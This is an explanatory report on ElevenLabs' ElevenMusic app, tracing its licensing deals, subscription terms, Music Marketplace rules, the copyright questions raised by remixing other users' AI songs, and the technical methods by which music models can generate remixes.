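# ElevenMusic: streaming and remixing other people's AI songs, and who owns the result

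## What ElevenMusic is, and the ideas needed to follow its story

ElevenMusic is an app and website where people stream songs that other users made with artificial intelligence (AI), remix them with AI and publish the results. It belongs to ElevenLabs, an AI audio company founded in 2022 that also sells synthetic speech, sound effects and video tools. Anyone can start for free on an iPhone or in a web browser.

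A visitor might open the Explore feed, which needs no account, and play a mellow soul song by a stranger. Wanting something to dance to, they sign in and ask for a remix in another genre, and the AI generates a new track. If they like it, they can publish it on a public page under their own artist name, where other people can play it and remix it again. Wieduwilt explains in *How to Use ElevenMusic*, a beginner's guide, that users enter an artist name when they first publish, and the app collects every later track on the same page. Users can also start without anyone else's song by typing a few words about a mood or a story, pasting in lyrics, or uploading their own track.

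The stranger's soul song is itself at least partly a product of AI. ElevenLabs' help page for new users, *What is ElevenMusic?*, states that "Every track on the platform is built on our Music model." But Roahn Hylton, the executive producer of an eight-track album that users of the app can remix, said that real artists made its songs and real singers performed the vocals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. A track on ElevenMusic may therefore contain a great deal of human work or little more than a typed sentence.

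### The model, the app and the production tool

Three things in this story have similar names. Eleven Music, with a space, is an AI model that turns a written description into a finished song, with or without vocals. ElevenMusic, without the space, is the consumer app, which came out eight months after the model. ElevenCreative is a separate production tool that uses the same music technology and is meant for people who need music for something else, such as a video or an advertisement.

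Press coverage has often treated the first two as the same thing. When the app reached the App Store, Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile* presented it as bringing the "Eleven Music platform" from the previous August to mobile. (Suno and Udio are the two best-known rival song generators.) Four weeks later, the same outlet wrote that ElevenLabs had first announced "ElevenMusic" about eight months before. In that August announcement, ElevenLabs (2025) introduced the model, which people could use on the company's main website, with permission to use its output commercially. The company didn't mention a streaming service or remixing other users' songs. A statement in an older article about what customers could do with "Eleven Music" in 2025 therefore may not apply to a song made in the app today.

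The model has changed too, and ElevenLabs now usually calls it Music, followed by a version number. In June 2026, ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI* listed three ways to use the same model, Music v2. These were the app, the production tool, and an API, a connection that lets developers build music generation into their own software. Music v2.5 followed in September and became the default in the app, but Mulliner (2026) told users in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* that the older version would stay.

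*ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026), which ElevenLabs published on November 23, 2026 and updated on November 30, is the clearest guide to how the app and the production tool currently differ. It recommends the app, ElevenMusic, for making a complete song, and the production tool, ElevenCreative, for making music for a video, ad, jingle or game. Both can generate a full song with vocals. In ElevenMusic, the user can then rework the song section by section, remix it and share it with other listeners. In ElevenCreative, the music becomes one layer of a project, alongside a voiceover, captions and sound effects, and a feature can score a video automatically.

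ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative also have separate pricing. ElevenMusic is free, or $9.99 a month for a Pro subscription. ElevenCreative is also free to start, but its paid tiers use the credits in a general ElevenLabs plan, and the commercial licence included in those paid plans covers the music. An ElevenMusic Pro plan adds no credits to an ElevenLabs account, and customers cannot spend ElevenLabs credits in the ElevenMusic app. White lists remixing tracks from a community of independent artists among the features that only ElevenMusic offers.

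Two other services are easy to confuse with these. One is the Music Marketplace, a library where ElevenLabs' users offer their AI songs to others for a fee. ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* lists remixing among the uses a buyer can pay for, but the buyer pays to use the song in a project, not to remix it in a listening app. The other is a planned platform on which fans will remix and combine songs by artists at Universal Music Group, one of the major record companies. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the platform and its agreement with Universal in September 2026. Only artists who agree beforehand will take part. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported that the platform had no name or release date and would operate separately from ElevenMusic.

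### One song, two copyrights

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, and most disputes about remixes depend on the difference between them. One covers the composition, which is the melody and lyrics. The other covers the sound recording, which is a particular performance of the composition as recorded and produced. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of "Rolling in the Deep". The music and words, written by Adele and Paul Epworth, are one work. Aretha Franklin's later recording of the song is another, and Adele's own recording is a third.

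The two copyrights can have different authors. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, the author of a composition is generally the composer, together with the lyricist if there is one. The author of a sound recording is the performer, the producer who processes the sounds and fixes them in the final recording, or both. Owning one copyright does not bring ownership of the other, so someone who owned Franklin's recording would have no claim on the tune, and vice versa.

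Franklin's version is a cover, a new recording of an existing composition. It uses the composition's melody and words but none of the sound of Adele's record. Under American law, the owner of a composition controls its first recording, but after that other people may record it if they pay the owner, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 50* explains. They do so under a compulsory licence, which the law makes available on set terms, so the singer doesn't need the songwriter's agreement.

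A traditional remix starts from an existing recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sampling Interpolations Beat Stores and More*, an introduction for musicians, defines it as a new version made by adding, removing or changing sounds in that recording. A producer who keeps Adele's vocal, speeds it up and puts a house beat underneath has made a remix. Because the result contains both Adele's recorded voice and the song she wrote with Epworth, it uses both copyrights, which different companies may own and license separately. A mashup combines pieces of two or more recordings.

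An AI remix partly resembles both of these. The user starts with an existing track, as the house producer does, but asks for a change instead of cutting and layering by hand, and the model generates a new track. ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic* briefly describes changes of genre, tempo or arrangement. If someone could request a bossa nova version of "Rolling in the Deep" this way, nobody would need to sing it again, as Franklin did, or work on the tapes. The new track might keep the tune and the words but replace every sound, which would make it more like a cover. It might also carry over something of Adele's voice, or keep so little of the original that a listener would not recognise it. What it keeps determines which of the two copyrights it involves, if any.

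### Owning a song and having permission to use it

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* lists, among the copyright owner's exclusive rights, the rights to copy the work, distribute it, perform it publicly, prepare new works based on it, and authorise other people to do these things. A licence is an authorisation for some of these uses, often for a fee or a limited time, and the owner keeps the copyright. A film studio that wants to play Adele's record over a closing scene needs one licence for the composition and another for the recording, but doesn't become the owner of either.

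The Music Marketplace works on the same principle. A buyer picks a type of use and pays for a matching licence, and the song's creator receives part of the money. Having a file is little proof of having rights to the song, since a person may have a perfect copy without the right to sell it, or may own a track they cannot download.

The word "rights" needs care for the same reason. Copyright comes from the law and arises automatically. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* explains that protection exists from the moment someone fixes an original work, for instance by recording it in an audio file. Mulliner used similar language about ElevenMusic, where rights "attach the moment you create a track", but those rights are what the company promises its customers under terms of use that vary by subscription. A company that promises not to claim a song still cannot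 create a copyright that the law does not recognise.

A derivative work is a new work based on an earlier one, such as a translation, a film of a novel or a musical arrangement. The copyright owner of the earlier work has the exclusive right to make one, so other people normally need permission. The law firm Romano Law gives the example of a guitarist who arranges pop tunes. Without permission, the guitarist may not sell the arrangements or even give copies away.

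A pro-rata pool is money that a company divides among recipients in proportion to some measure, most often streams. If the pool for a month holds $10,000 and one artist's tracks account for 2 percent of all streams, the artist receives $200. Each share also depends on everyone else's streams, so if total streams double while the pool stays the same size, an artist with the same number of streams as before earns $100. Wieduwilt describes ElevenMusic's payments to its artists this way, as based on their share of total streams on the platform.

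### Timeline

- August 5, 2025: ElevenLabs releases the Eleven Music model and announces agreements with Merlin, which licenses music on behalf of independent labels, and with the music publisher Kobalt.
- January 2026: The company brings out *The Eleven Album*, for which participating artists used the model.
- March 2026: The Music Marketplace opens. By then users have made nearly 14 million tracks with the model, as Music Business Worldwide reported from company figures.
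- April 1, 2026: The ElevenMusic app reaches the App Store.
- April 29, 2026: ElevenLabs relaunches ElevenMusic with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists. ElevenLabs' *Introducing ElevenMusic* carries the promise that the service "turns passive listeners into active participants".
- August 2026: The app gains a library of sounds and loops, an editor for single sections of a song, and Muse, a conversational co-writer.
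- September 10, 2026: ElevenLabs and Universal Music Group announce their agreement.
- September 11, 2026: Music v2.5 arrives, along with downloads and rights for users on every plan. ElevenMusic blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs.

Suppose one user writes lyrics and has the model set them as a soul ballad. A second user remixes the ballad into techno, and a third turns the techno version into a lullaby that attracts listeners. The ballad is the source track of the techno version, which is the source track of the lullaby, and the three tracks form a remix chain. Who, if anyone, is the author of the lullaby, given that a model generated the sound and two other users supplied the material it started from? If its streams earn money, does any of it go to the person who wrote the words, or to the musicians whose recordings helped to train the model? Can the third user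 release the lullaby on Spotify, and can the first user have it taken down?

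## August 2025 to March 2026: from licensed background music to a marketplace for users' songs

The music licences that ElevenLabs signed in the summer of 2025 allowed it to train its model on existing songs in return for payments to the songs' owners. The parties announced nothing about listeners remixing one another's tracks, and ElevenLabs did not yet have an app for doing so. Kobalt, one of the licensors, expected the model to supply background music. Seven months later, ElevenLabs opened the Music Marketplace, where users could license and remix each other's songs, and questions about who owned those songs became harder to avoid.

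### What the training licences covered

The first of these partners was SourceAudio, a platform where producers of films, television and advertisements find music to license. On July 22, SourceAudio (2025) announced that ElevenLabs would have access to millions of songs whose owners had already cleared them for AI training. The owners of 14 million songs on the platform had opted in to such licensing, on conditions that included a ban on directly replicating a song.

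The agreements with Merlin and Kobalt followed on August 5, the day the model came out. Training on a commercial song normally involves two copyrights, so ElevenLabs needed Merlin for the recordings and Kobalt for the compositions. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reported that, for a song to qualify, Kobalt had to control all of the composition's mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce it in recordings) and Merlin had to have cleared the matching recording. A song with two writers, only one of them with Kobalt, would usually have failed. Songs that qualified were included only if their owners opted in.

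In its launch announcement in August 2025, ElevenLabs reserved the Merlin and Kobalt catalogues for a later model called Eleven Music Pro, due "in the coming months". Music Business Worldwide understood that the basic model available at launch had been trained on production music, which libraries stock for use in the background of video and speech. Later models had version numbers instead of the Pro name, and by January 2026 the company was referring more loosely to "Eleven Music models" in which Merlin's and Kobalt's artists could take part. It remains unclear how much of either catalogue was used to train any of these models.

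Kobalt explained the plan to its songwriters in an email that Billboard obtained. Kobalt wrote that the model would help power a "scalable, AI-driven production music library" for studios, brands and creators, and would add to the usual uses of a songwriter's work without replacing them. Its examples were background music for brands, agencies and studios, novelty songs, and music that people could safely use in social media posts. The agreement was worldwide and had a two-year term, which ends in August 2027 if it began with the announcement. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, called it a "pilot" in a note to clients.

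The deal also split royalties roughly in half between publishers and the recording side, Music Business Worldwide reported. Publishers typically receive about 25 percent of streaming royalties and the recording side about 75 percent. American publishers often blame their smaller share on the law behind the compulsory licence, which they argue keeps them from bargaining freely. That law does not apply to AI training, so they could ask for more. Kobalt also obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically gives it any better terms that a recording company later negotiates. This protects songwriters, but it might put off a large label that wants more than half.

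### What "fully licensed" leaves open

ElevenLabs has since advertised its music service as "fully licensed", referring to the material used to train the model. Major record companies were suing Suno and Udio over their training material in 2025, so the difference mattered commercially and to the musicians concerned. But a training licence from Kobalt does not determine whether one user may turn another user's ballad into techno, or which of them should receive the money if the techno version becomes popular. Both depend on the terms users accept when they sign up and on copyright law.

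A licence for the training material does not guarantee that a generated song is free of other people's rights. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2025), dated the day before the launch, offered the service "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of title or non-infringement. The company did try to reduce the risk. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* reported that users could not name an artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or label in a prompt, or paste in a recognisable part of an existing lyric. Kobalt told its clients that an outside company would detect and block copyrighted elements in the model's output, and that there would be "no identifiable soundalikes". These measures protect musicians outside the service but do little for a user whose own AI song someone else wants to copy.

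### How the training royalty works

Participants in the Kobalt deal receive a share of a royalty pool. According to the email, the share depends on how many of their works ElevenLabs used to train the model relative to everyone else's. A source close to the deal told Billboard that the share also depends on popularity, as measured by "digital proxies", meaning the songs' figures on other digital platforms. The source would not say which figures. Merlin's deal reportedly pays similarly.

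The formula below is a reconstruction from that description, not one that either company published:

share = n·w / Σ(n·w)

Here n is the number of a participant's works in the training data, w is the average popularity weight of those works, and Σ is the sum of the products for all participants. Suppose one songwriter has 10 works with a weight of 1, and another has 5 works with a weight of 4. Their products are 10 and 20, which add up to 30, so the first receives one third of the pool and the second two thirds. If only the number of works counted, the shares would be reversed. As in any pro-rata pool, new participants would shrink both songwriters' shares, even though the model had learned just as much from their work.

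The calculation does not depend on what users generate, so the first songwriter's share would stay the same even if thousands of people made songs that owed something to that songwriter's work. The weighting also rewards success on other platforms, which may have little to do with how useful a song was for training. A prolific composer of obscure production music could supply much of the data and receive a small part of the money. The size of the pool is not public, so these fractions cannot be converted into dollars.

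This training royalty is separate from the payments for streams in the later app. When ElevenLabs relaunched the app in April 2026, Billboard found it unclear whether the change would affect the royalty.

### What customers could do with their songs

In 2025, people generated music under a general ElevenLabs plan, and their rights depended on the plan. The free plan allowed 11 minutes of music a month, with no downloads and no commercial use. Under the model terms that ElevenLabs (2025) issued on August 14, customers on the self-serve paid plans, from Starter up to Business, could use their songs commercially online, but not in films, on broadcast television or radio, or at large public events. Enterprise customers, who negotiate their own contracts, did not have those limits but could not release songs on services such as Spotify.

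Billboard had reported on launch day that Starter customers could not release songs on streaming services either. The August 14 terms contain no such ban, so the reporters may have seen an earlier version. The general terms were also hard to reconcile with the model terms. The general terms forbade customers to sell, license or distribute a track "on a standalone basis", but the model terms let Creator subscribers put songs on Spotify, where songs are distributed on their own.

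In November, ElevenLabs introduced stricter rules for new customers. Its *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) barred Starter customers from putting songs on streaming services and required everyone on a self-serve plan to credit the company wherever a song appeared. More expensive plans allowed more uses. A Creator subscriber could use a song in an ordinary social media post but not in a podcast. A Pro subscriber could use one in an unsponsored podcast or a small independent game, and online advertising required the Scale plan. Customers who moved to a cheaper plan kept their old rights for songs they had already made.

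Most of these steps no longer applied by October 2026. Under ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), even the free plan permits commercial use outside film, television, radio and larger video games. The rule on streaming services has changed more slowly, as the table shows.

| General ElevenLabs plan | Release on streaming services, August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No |
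| Starter | Yes | No | No |
| Creator, Pro, Scale and Business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | No | By individual agreement | Yes |

The general terms of August 2025 barred customers from building a music library for any commercial purpose. The model terms ten days later allowed libraries of up to 100 tracks on most paid plans, but the November rules prohibited libraries of any size on every self-serve plan. Customers on those plans were therefore not permitted to offer their AI tracks as a catalogue.

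### The Eleven Album

Before opening its own library, ElevenLabs used well-known musicians to show what its model could do. *The Eleven Album*, released on January 21, 2026, had 13 named contributors, including Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel, the Brazilian producer KondZilla and the songwriter Emily Falvey. Falvey generated a tropical house track and wrote a song over it. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing The Eleven Album*, others used the model to try new genres or speed up production.

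The human contribution varied widely from song to song. Minnelli's track had spoken lines over an AI-made dance arrangement. The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* reported that, after critics objected, she said AI had made the arrangement but had not copied her voice. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album*, citing Billboard, described other songs on the album as entirely AI-generated, some of them imitating the voices of famous people who had agreed to it.

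ElevenLabs (2026) announced that the contributors kept "full ownership of their work", released the tracks through their own streaming channels and received all of the streaming revenue. Minnelli, who recalled her parents creating things that other people owned, praised the company for letting anyone be "a creator and owner". An ordinary customer on the Starter plan, however, could not have put the same song on Spotify.

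### How the Music Marketplace works

The Music Marketplace opened inside ElevenCreative on March 19, 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026). It extended ElevenLabs' existing system for synthetic voices, which had paid more than $11 million to people who shared a copy of their own voice. ElevenLabs' *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative* suggested that buyers use the songs in YouTube videos, advertisements, games and shops. The marketplace was similar to the production library that Kobalt had described to its songwriters, except that users supplied the songs.

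Buyers choose between three usage types:

- **Social Media** covers the buyer's own channels, including podcasts and videos that earn money.
- **Paid Marketing** adds advertisements, client projects and commercial products.
- **Offline** adds live events, physical venues and playback in shops.

Film, television, radio and large games require a separate agreement. No usage type lets a buyer release the song on a streaming service, resell it or claim to own it.

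A buyer with a paid subscription can download and remix the song any number of times. If the subscription ends, the buyer may keep using the music but cannot make new remixes. Every remix stays under the licence of its source track, so a business that bought a ballad for its social media channels cannot use a techno remix of it in a paid advertisement. The ban on reselling also applies to remixes, so the buyer apparently cannot list the techno version on the Marketplace for someone else to remix, and a remix chain there would stop after one step.

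Before fees and taxes, the seller's share of each purchase starts at 25 percent of the price and rises over time for active users, according to ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?* Sellers can upload five tracks a day and publish one variation of each, and publishing a second variation replaces the first. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* says creators earn each time a paid subscriber remixes or licenses a track. But ElevenLabs ties payment to the purchase, so a creator seems to earn only once from a buyer who remixes a song twenty times.

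ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), which buyers and sellers must accept, sets many of the seller's terms. ElevenLabs sets the price and can change the factors that determine a seller's earnings. Sellers keep all rights in their songs "as between you and ElevenLabs", but allow the company to host, distribute and sublicense them. They also give up any other royalties from ElevenLabs and buyers, so if a chain of shops plays a song all year under an Offline licence, the seller gets a share of the purchase price and nothing for the plays.

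A seller can withdraw a song at any time by deleting it, but people who have already bought it may continue to use it. However, under another clause, a buyer's licence lasts only as long as ElevenLabs permits the buyer to use the Marketplace, and the company may remove anyone's access at its discretion.

### Selling songs that nobody may own

The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* quickly criticized the marketplace, arguing that AI-generated music has no copyright protection because it has no human author in the traditional sense. People in the voice marketplace had at least offered something of their own, but a person who typed a sentence and listed the resulting song might have no exclusive right in it to license. The article also noted that ElevenLabs did not promise that songs would be unique and that users carried the legal risk.

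How far the first point holds depends on what the person contributed to the track. Someone who wrote the lyrics is in a stronger position than someone who asked for "upbeat summer pop". The terms do not settle this, because ElevenLabs can give up its own claim to a song but cannot give the seller a copyright.

The Marketplace can still function without a copyright in the song, because its rules are a contract. A buyer who puts a song on Spotify breaks an agreement with ElevenLabs, whether or not anyone holds the copyright. But someone who hears the song in a buyer's advertisement and copies it has made no such agreement, so the seller would need a copyright, or some other legal right, to stop them.

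Marketplace licences are non-exclusive, so a brand's competitor could license the same song. The addendum also warns that Marketplace songs may be "similar or identical" to what other users generate. Two sellers could therefore list nearly the same track, and a brand that licensed one might hear the other in a competitor's video.

The liability terms also favour ElevenLabs. Its launch post promised that every track was "commercially licensed", but under the addendum it offers the Marketplace "as is", without warranties and generally without refunds. The October 2026 terms require customers to check that a song doesn't infringe other people's rights before they publish it. A buyer who found that a licensed track copied an existing song would therefore have little recourse against ElevenLabs. The seller, who may have typed one sentence and never heard the existing song, could also face a claim.

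## April 2026: listening, remixing and publishing in one app

On April 1, 2026, ElevenLabs released the ElevenMusic app for people who wanted to listen to music. Its Music Marketplace, which had opened less than two weeks earlier, served people who needed a song for something else, such as a video or a shop. Users of the app could remix each other's songs from the first day, but the company did not promote this feature much at first. On April 29, it relaunched ElevenMusic and presented listening, remixing, publishing and earning as parts of one service. Reports of the "launch" of ElevenMusic may refer to either date.

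### The App Store release of April 1

The app appeared in the App Store several weeks before anyone could download it. In the listing, ElevenLabs (2026) promised personal recommendations, an "indie-first catalog" and simple tools for making original tracks. It did not mention remixing, publishing one's own songs or earning money from them.

The app looked much like an ordinary streaming service, with top charts, trending tracks, new releases, and stations for moods such as Focus, Late Night and Chill. But listeners could also have the app remix another user's song by typing a description of the changes they wanted. Free users could make seven songs a day, and Music Business Worldwide reported that remixes counted towards that limit.

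A Pro subscription cost $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year and allowed 500 tracks a month. It also included more than 500 GB of storage and a wider choice of styles. The App Store listing showed an annual price of $7.99, which is almost certainly the annual plan's price per month, since $95.90 divided by 12 is $7.99.

Prices have stayed the same since then, but the track limits have fallen. The ElevenLabs help page *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists five tracks a day on the free plan and 400 a month on Pro, and Wieduwilt reports the same numbers.

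| | App Store release, April 1 | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan | 7 tracks a day | 5 tracks a day |
| Pro plan | 500 tracks a month | 400 tracks a month |
| Pro price, paid monthly | $9.99 a month | $9.99 a month |
| Pro price, paid yearly | $95.90 a year | $7.99 a month |

The exact date of the change is uncertain, so someone who signed up on April 29 may have had either allowance. Over a 30-day month, the change cut a free user's maximum from 210 tracks to 150. Pro subscribers could also split a finished song into parts such as vocals and drums (stem separation), generate cover art, and see statistics on their songs.

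### The relaunch of April 29

In its relaunch announcement, ElevenLabs called ElevenMusic a "fan engagement layer", a place where artists could involve their audience in making the music. Derek Cournoyer, the company's music strategy lead, described it as "a new gateway into DJing". Users could publish original tracks and remixes, and earn money from either if enough people listened. The service was available on the web and on iPhones.

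Billboard saw a significant shift in the business plan, from the production library that Kobalt had described to its songwriters to a service for everyday music fans. The older business continued through the Marketplace and the production tool, so the company was adding a second audience. For Kobalt's songwriters, the change meant that a model they might have helped train for background music now also made songs that people chose to listen to.

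### What there was to remix

ElevenLabs announced that the service started with "over 4,000 independent and emerging artists already creating on the platform". Billboard described them as about 4,000 human artists, mostly emerging acts, whose music users could stream or remix. Readers could easily take this to mean that 4,000 singers and bands had delivered their existing records, as they would to Spotify.

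Most of the evidence suggests that the 4,000 artists were people who had made songs with ElevenLabs' music model, whether or not they had a musical career elsewhere. The company says the model underlies every track on the platform, which would exclude records made without it. It also said that the artists were "creating" there, and anyone who publishes a track in the app becomes an artist. Billboard's description can still be accurate, because a human artist can publish a song whose every sound came from a model. The figure does not give the size of the catalogue, since each artist could publish many tracks.

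The software directory ustack.app reports that the ElevenMusic site labelled some tracks "Original recording" and others "ELEVEN REMIX". The first label could mean that musicians recorded those songs in the usual way, or it could simply distinguish a source track from its remixes. A third-party directory is weak evidence against the company's own statement, but still a reason not to assume that every song began as a typed prompt. A track in the app can also start from an uploaded recording made entirely by people.

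ElevenLabs does not always use the word "artist" to mean a person in its publicity. *Meet the Eleven Album*, which introduces the contributors to both of the company's albums, includes Kai, a "virtual anime DJ", and angelbaby, a "virtual artist trapped in another dimension". Both appear to belong to the first album, because Music Business Worldwide did not name either among the acts on the second.

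*Eleven Album Vol. 2* came out with the relaunch and gave users more polished songs to work on. Its eight tracks featured Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. The first album had relied on famous names such as Liza Minnelli, but the second, according to Music Business Worldwide, highlighted songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. Kes, for example, is a Grammy-winning singer and songwriter with credits on music by Rihanna and Chris Brown. Danger Twins is a project of the Nashville songwriter Amy Stroup, whose music has appeared in more than 30 film and television productions.

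The first album came out through the contributors' own streaming channels, but ElevenLabs designed the second for its own app, where listeners could remix the songs. Hylton, the executive producer who had said the second album's singers were real, also said the platform would leave ownership with artists and writers. If Hylton and the help page are both right, the musicians wrote and sang the songs and used the model for some other part of the work, as Emily Falvey had done on the first album. How the work was divided on each of the eight tracks is not public.

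### Whether artists could refuse

The artists on *Eleven Album Vol. 2* took part in a project whose stated purpose was remixing, so they presumably agreed to it. Whether the other 4,000 agreed is less clear. According to Suno's *Remix FAQ's*, creators on Suno can switch remixing on or off for each song at any time. ElevenLabs mentioned no such switch in its relaunch announcement or its introductory help page, though it may have offered one.

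Publishing is a separate step from generating, so a user who wanted no remixes could have left a song unpublished, giving up the public page, the listeners and any chance of earning. This may not have mattered much to a hobbyist who had made a song by typing a sentence, but a singer who had uploaded her own recording would have benefited from a setting that allowed streaming without remixing.

Suno also links every remix back to the original song, however many versions people make. ElevenLabs said at the relaunch that its licensed model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community", but did not describe how credit would appear on a remix, or on a remix of a remix.

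### The Believe licence

On April 30, the day after the relaunch, the music company Believe confirmed that it had signed a licensing agreement with ElevenLabs. Believe distributes music for independent artists and labels and owns TuneCore, which musicians pay to place their songs on streaming services. Believe announced at the same time that it and TuneCore would refuse to distribute AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms.

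The two announcements gave ElevenLabs a commercial advantage. TuneCore would no longer send songs from unlicensed generators to Spotify, but it presumably would send songs made with ElevenLabs' model, if ElevenLabs' own rules allowed users to release them outside the service. The ban also gave Believe a way to press other AI companies to buy a licence too.

The agreement may not have brought Believe's artists into the app. Music Business Worldwide's account mentions no terms, such as whether the licence covered training, remixing or both, or whether individual artists had to opt in. If every track on ElevenMusic does come from the model, users could not stream Believe's ordinary catalogue there. Four months later, Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* named Believe, Merlin and Kobalt as ElevenLabs' music licensors but did not describe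 what Believe had licensed.

### Making a remix, step by step

Listeners have to sign in to remix someone else's song from the Explore feed, and they then describe the change they want in words. Wieduwilt found that keywords gave the model clearer direction than a sentence, so "techno, driving, dark, female vocals" may work better than "make this something I could dance to".

When making a new song on the app's Studio page, users can also choose a length between 15 seconds and five minutes, ask for an instrumental, and enter lyrics separately from the description of the sound. If they leave the lyrics field empty, an AI model writes the words. Users can choose between a "Deep" option from xAI, for more nuanced lyrics, and a faster one from OpenAI. A song's lyrics and sound may therefore come from different companies' models. Wieduwilt describes these settings for songs made from scratch,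 and a remix may offer fewer of them.

The track takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate. A free user gets one version, and a Pro subscriber gets up to four to choose from. If none works, the user changes the keywords and tries again, which uses up more of the allowance. It is unclear whether four versions count as one track or four. If they count as four, Pro's 400 tracks a month amount to 100 attempts.

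Once the user publishes the techno version to their artist page, other people can remix it with no more work than the first remix took. The user in this example chose a song, wrote four keywords and approved a result, all in perhaps two or three minutes.

### Composer and Muse

A prompt gives the user little control over detail. If the techno version has a good verse and a dull chorus, generating the whole track again may improve the chorus and lose the verse. Music v2, which ElevenLabs released on May 26, partly solved this by letting users regenerate only a selected section of a track. On August 25 the company released Composer, a full editor built around this ability.

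ElevenLabs' *Composer* explains that a user can start with lyrics, a track, a prompt or nothing. The user can change the style, tempo, energy, instruments, key or length of one section without changing the rest. Composer produces several takes of a verse or chorus to compare side by side. Users can also rearrange the song, for instance by doubling the chorus or adding an ending. A user who rewrites one line in the second verse can regenerate only that verse.

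Composer lets users remix more slowly and deliberately. A user can keep the techno verse, try five choruses and move the bridge, instead of accepting or rejecting a complete track. But ElevenLabs introduced Composer as a tool for a user's "own lyrics or track" and did not say whether someone could open a stranger's song in it directly. They might have to generate a remix first and then edit it.

Muse, the conversational co-writer, followed on August 27. White describes it as taking users from an idea to a finished track, so they can talk an idea through instead of thinking of the right keywords. Muse can help users with decisions they would rather not make alone, while Composer gives them more decisions to make. A user might need both, since someone who has never written a song may not know what is wrong with a chorus.

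ElevenLabs also added features called Mixes, Tools, Vocals and References between June 18 and July 23, and a library of sounds and loops on August 13. Its rivals made similar changes. Google added song editing to its Flow Music service on July 24, and Suno released a new version of its production software on August 13.

### How a model can generate a new track from an old one

An AI model that remixes a song usually works on a compressed version of the recording, whereas a producer remixing by hand works on the recording itself. Audio at the quality ElevenLabs advertises contains 44,100 measurements a second, so a three-minute song has nearly eight million in each stereo channel. A program called an encoder turns these into a much shorter series of numbers, from which another program, the decoder, can rebuild something very close to the original sound.

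Music models produce such a series in two main ways. Some predict it piece by piece, the way a chatbot predicts the next word. Others, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a song is left. Some systems combine the two, with a language model planning the song and a diffusion model filling in the sound.

To remix a track, the system has to bring it into this process. One method is conditioning, which means giving the model extra information that its output should match. Software can extract the ballad's lyrics as text and its tune as a sequence of pitches, then pass both to the model with the instruction "techno". The model generates all of the sound afresh, guided by the words and the tune. If it receives only a summary of the ballad's style, it will generate a different song with a similar feel.

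A diffusion model can also start from the source track itself. The system adds noise to the encoded ballad and has the model remove it again while following the new prompt. A standard way of mixing the two is:

z = √a · s + √(1 − a) · n

Here s is the encoded source track, n is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source remains. If a is 0.9, the source has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. The result will probably stay close to the ballad, perhaps too close to become techno. If a is 0.1, the weights are reversed, so the model can follow the prompt freely but may lose the tune. Udio's *Remixing Your Music* describes a similar choice between subtle and major changes but does not explain how Udio's system produces them.

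A third method, masking, suits changes to one part of a song. To change a chorus, for example, the system hides it, and the model fills the gap using the verses on either side as context. Composer's results are consistent with masking, since the rest of the song stays the same when one section is changed.

Finally, a system can separate the vocal from the instruments and generate a new accompaniment around it. This is closest to what a house producer does with Adele's vocal, and it is the method most likely to keep the original singer's performance in the remix.

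### What ElevenLabs has disclosed about its own method

ElevenLabs has not published a technical account of how ElevenMusic makes a remix. It describes the result as a change of genre, tempo or arrangement, which any of these methods could produce. A change of tempo may not need a generative model, because ordinary audio software can speed up a recording.

The company has been more specific about Audio Reference, a related feature in its production tool that lets a paying customer upload up to about 30 seconds of music to guide a new song. ElevenLabs' *What is Audio Reference?* says the upload influences the sound, production style, instruments, tempo and mood, and that the system screens it for copyright first. The feature "does not copy or remix the uploaded audio", and the result is a new composition. ElevenLabs' *Can Audio Reference remix a song or change its genre?* says it can do neither,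 and warns that a jazz reference may give poor results for a rap track.

Audio Reference therefore keeps roughly the qualities that a genre remix has to change. Turning a soul ballad into techno changes its instruments, tempo and mood, so people can recognise the song only if its words or tune remain. Audio Reference alone would work poorly for this, so ElevenMusic probably gives its model other information about the source track.

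The company's wording in the app is less clear. In September, Mulliner referred to "prompted and reference generation" and said that the tracks users cannot download "reference other artists' songs". This suggests that ElevenLabs treats a remix as one kind of reference, but it does not show whether the model receives the whole source track, a short extract or only a description.

### What can survive from the source track

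In principle, any part of a song can carry over into an AI remix, depending on the method.

| Part of the source track | How it could survive |
|---|---|
| Lyrics | The model receives the words as text, and a new voice sings them. |
| Melody | The model follows the original pitches, or starts from a copy of the track with little noise added. |
| Structure | The sections keep their order and length, even if every sound changes. |
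| Voice | The model imitates the singer, or the system keeps the separated vocal. |
| Recorded sound | The system keeps part of the original audio, such as a vocal or an unchanged section. |

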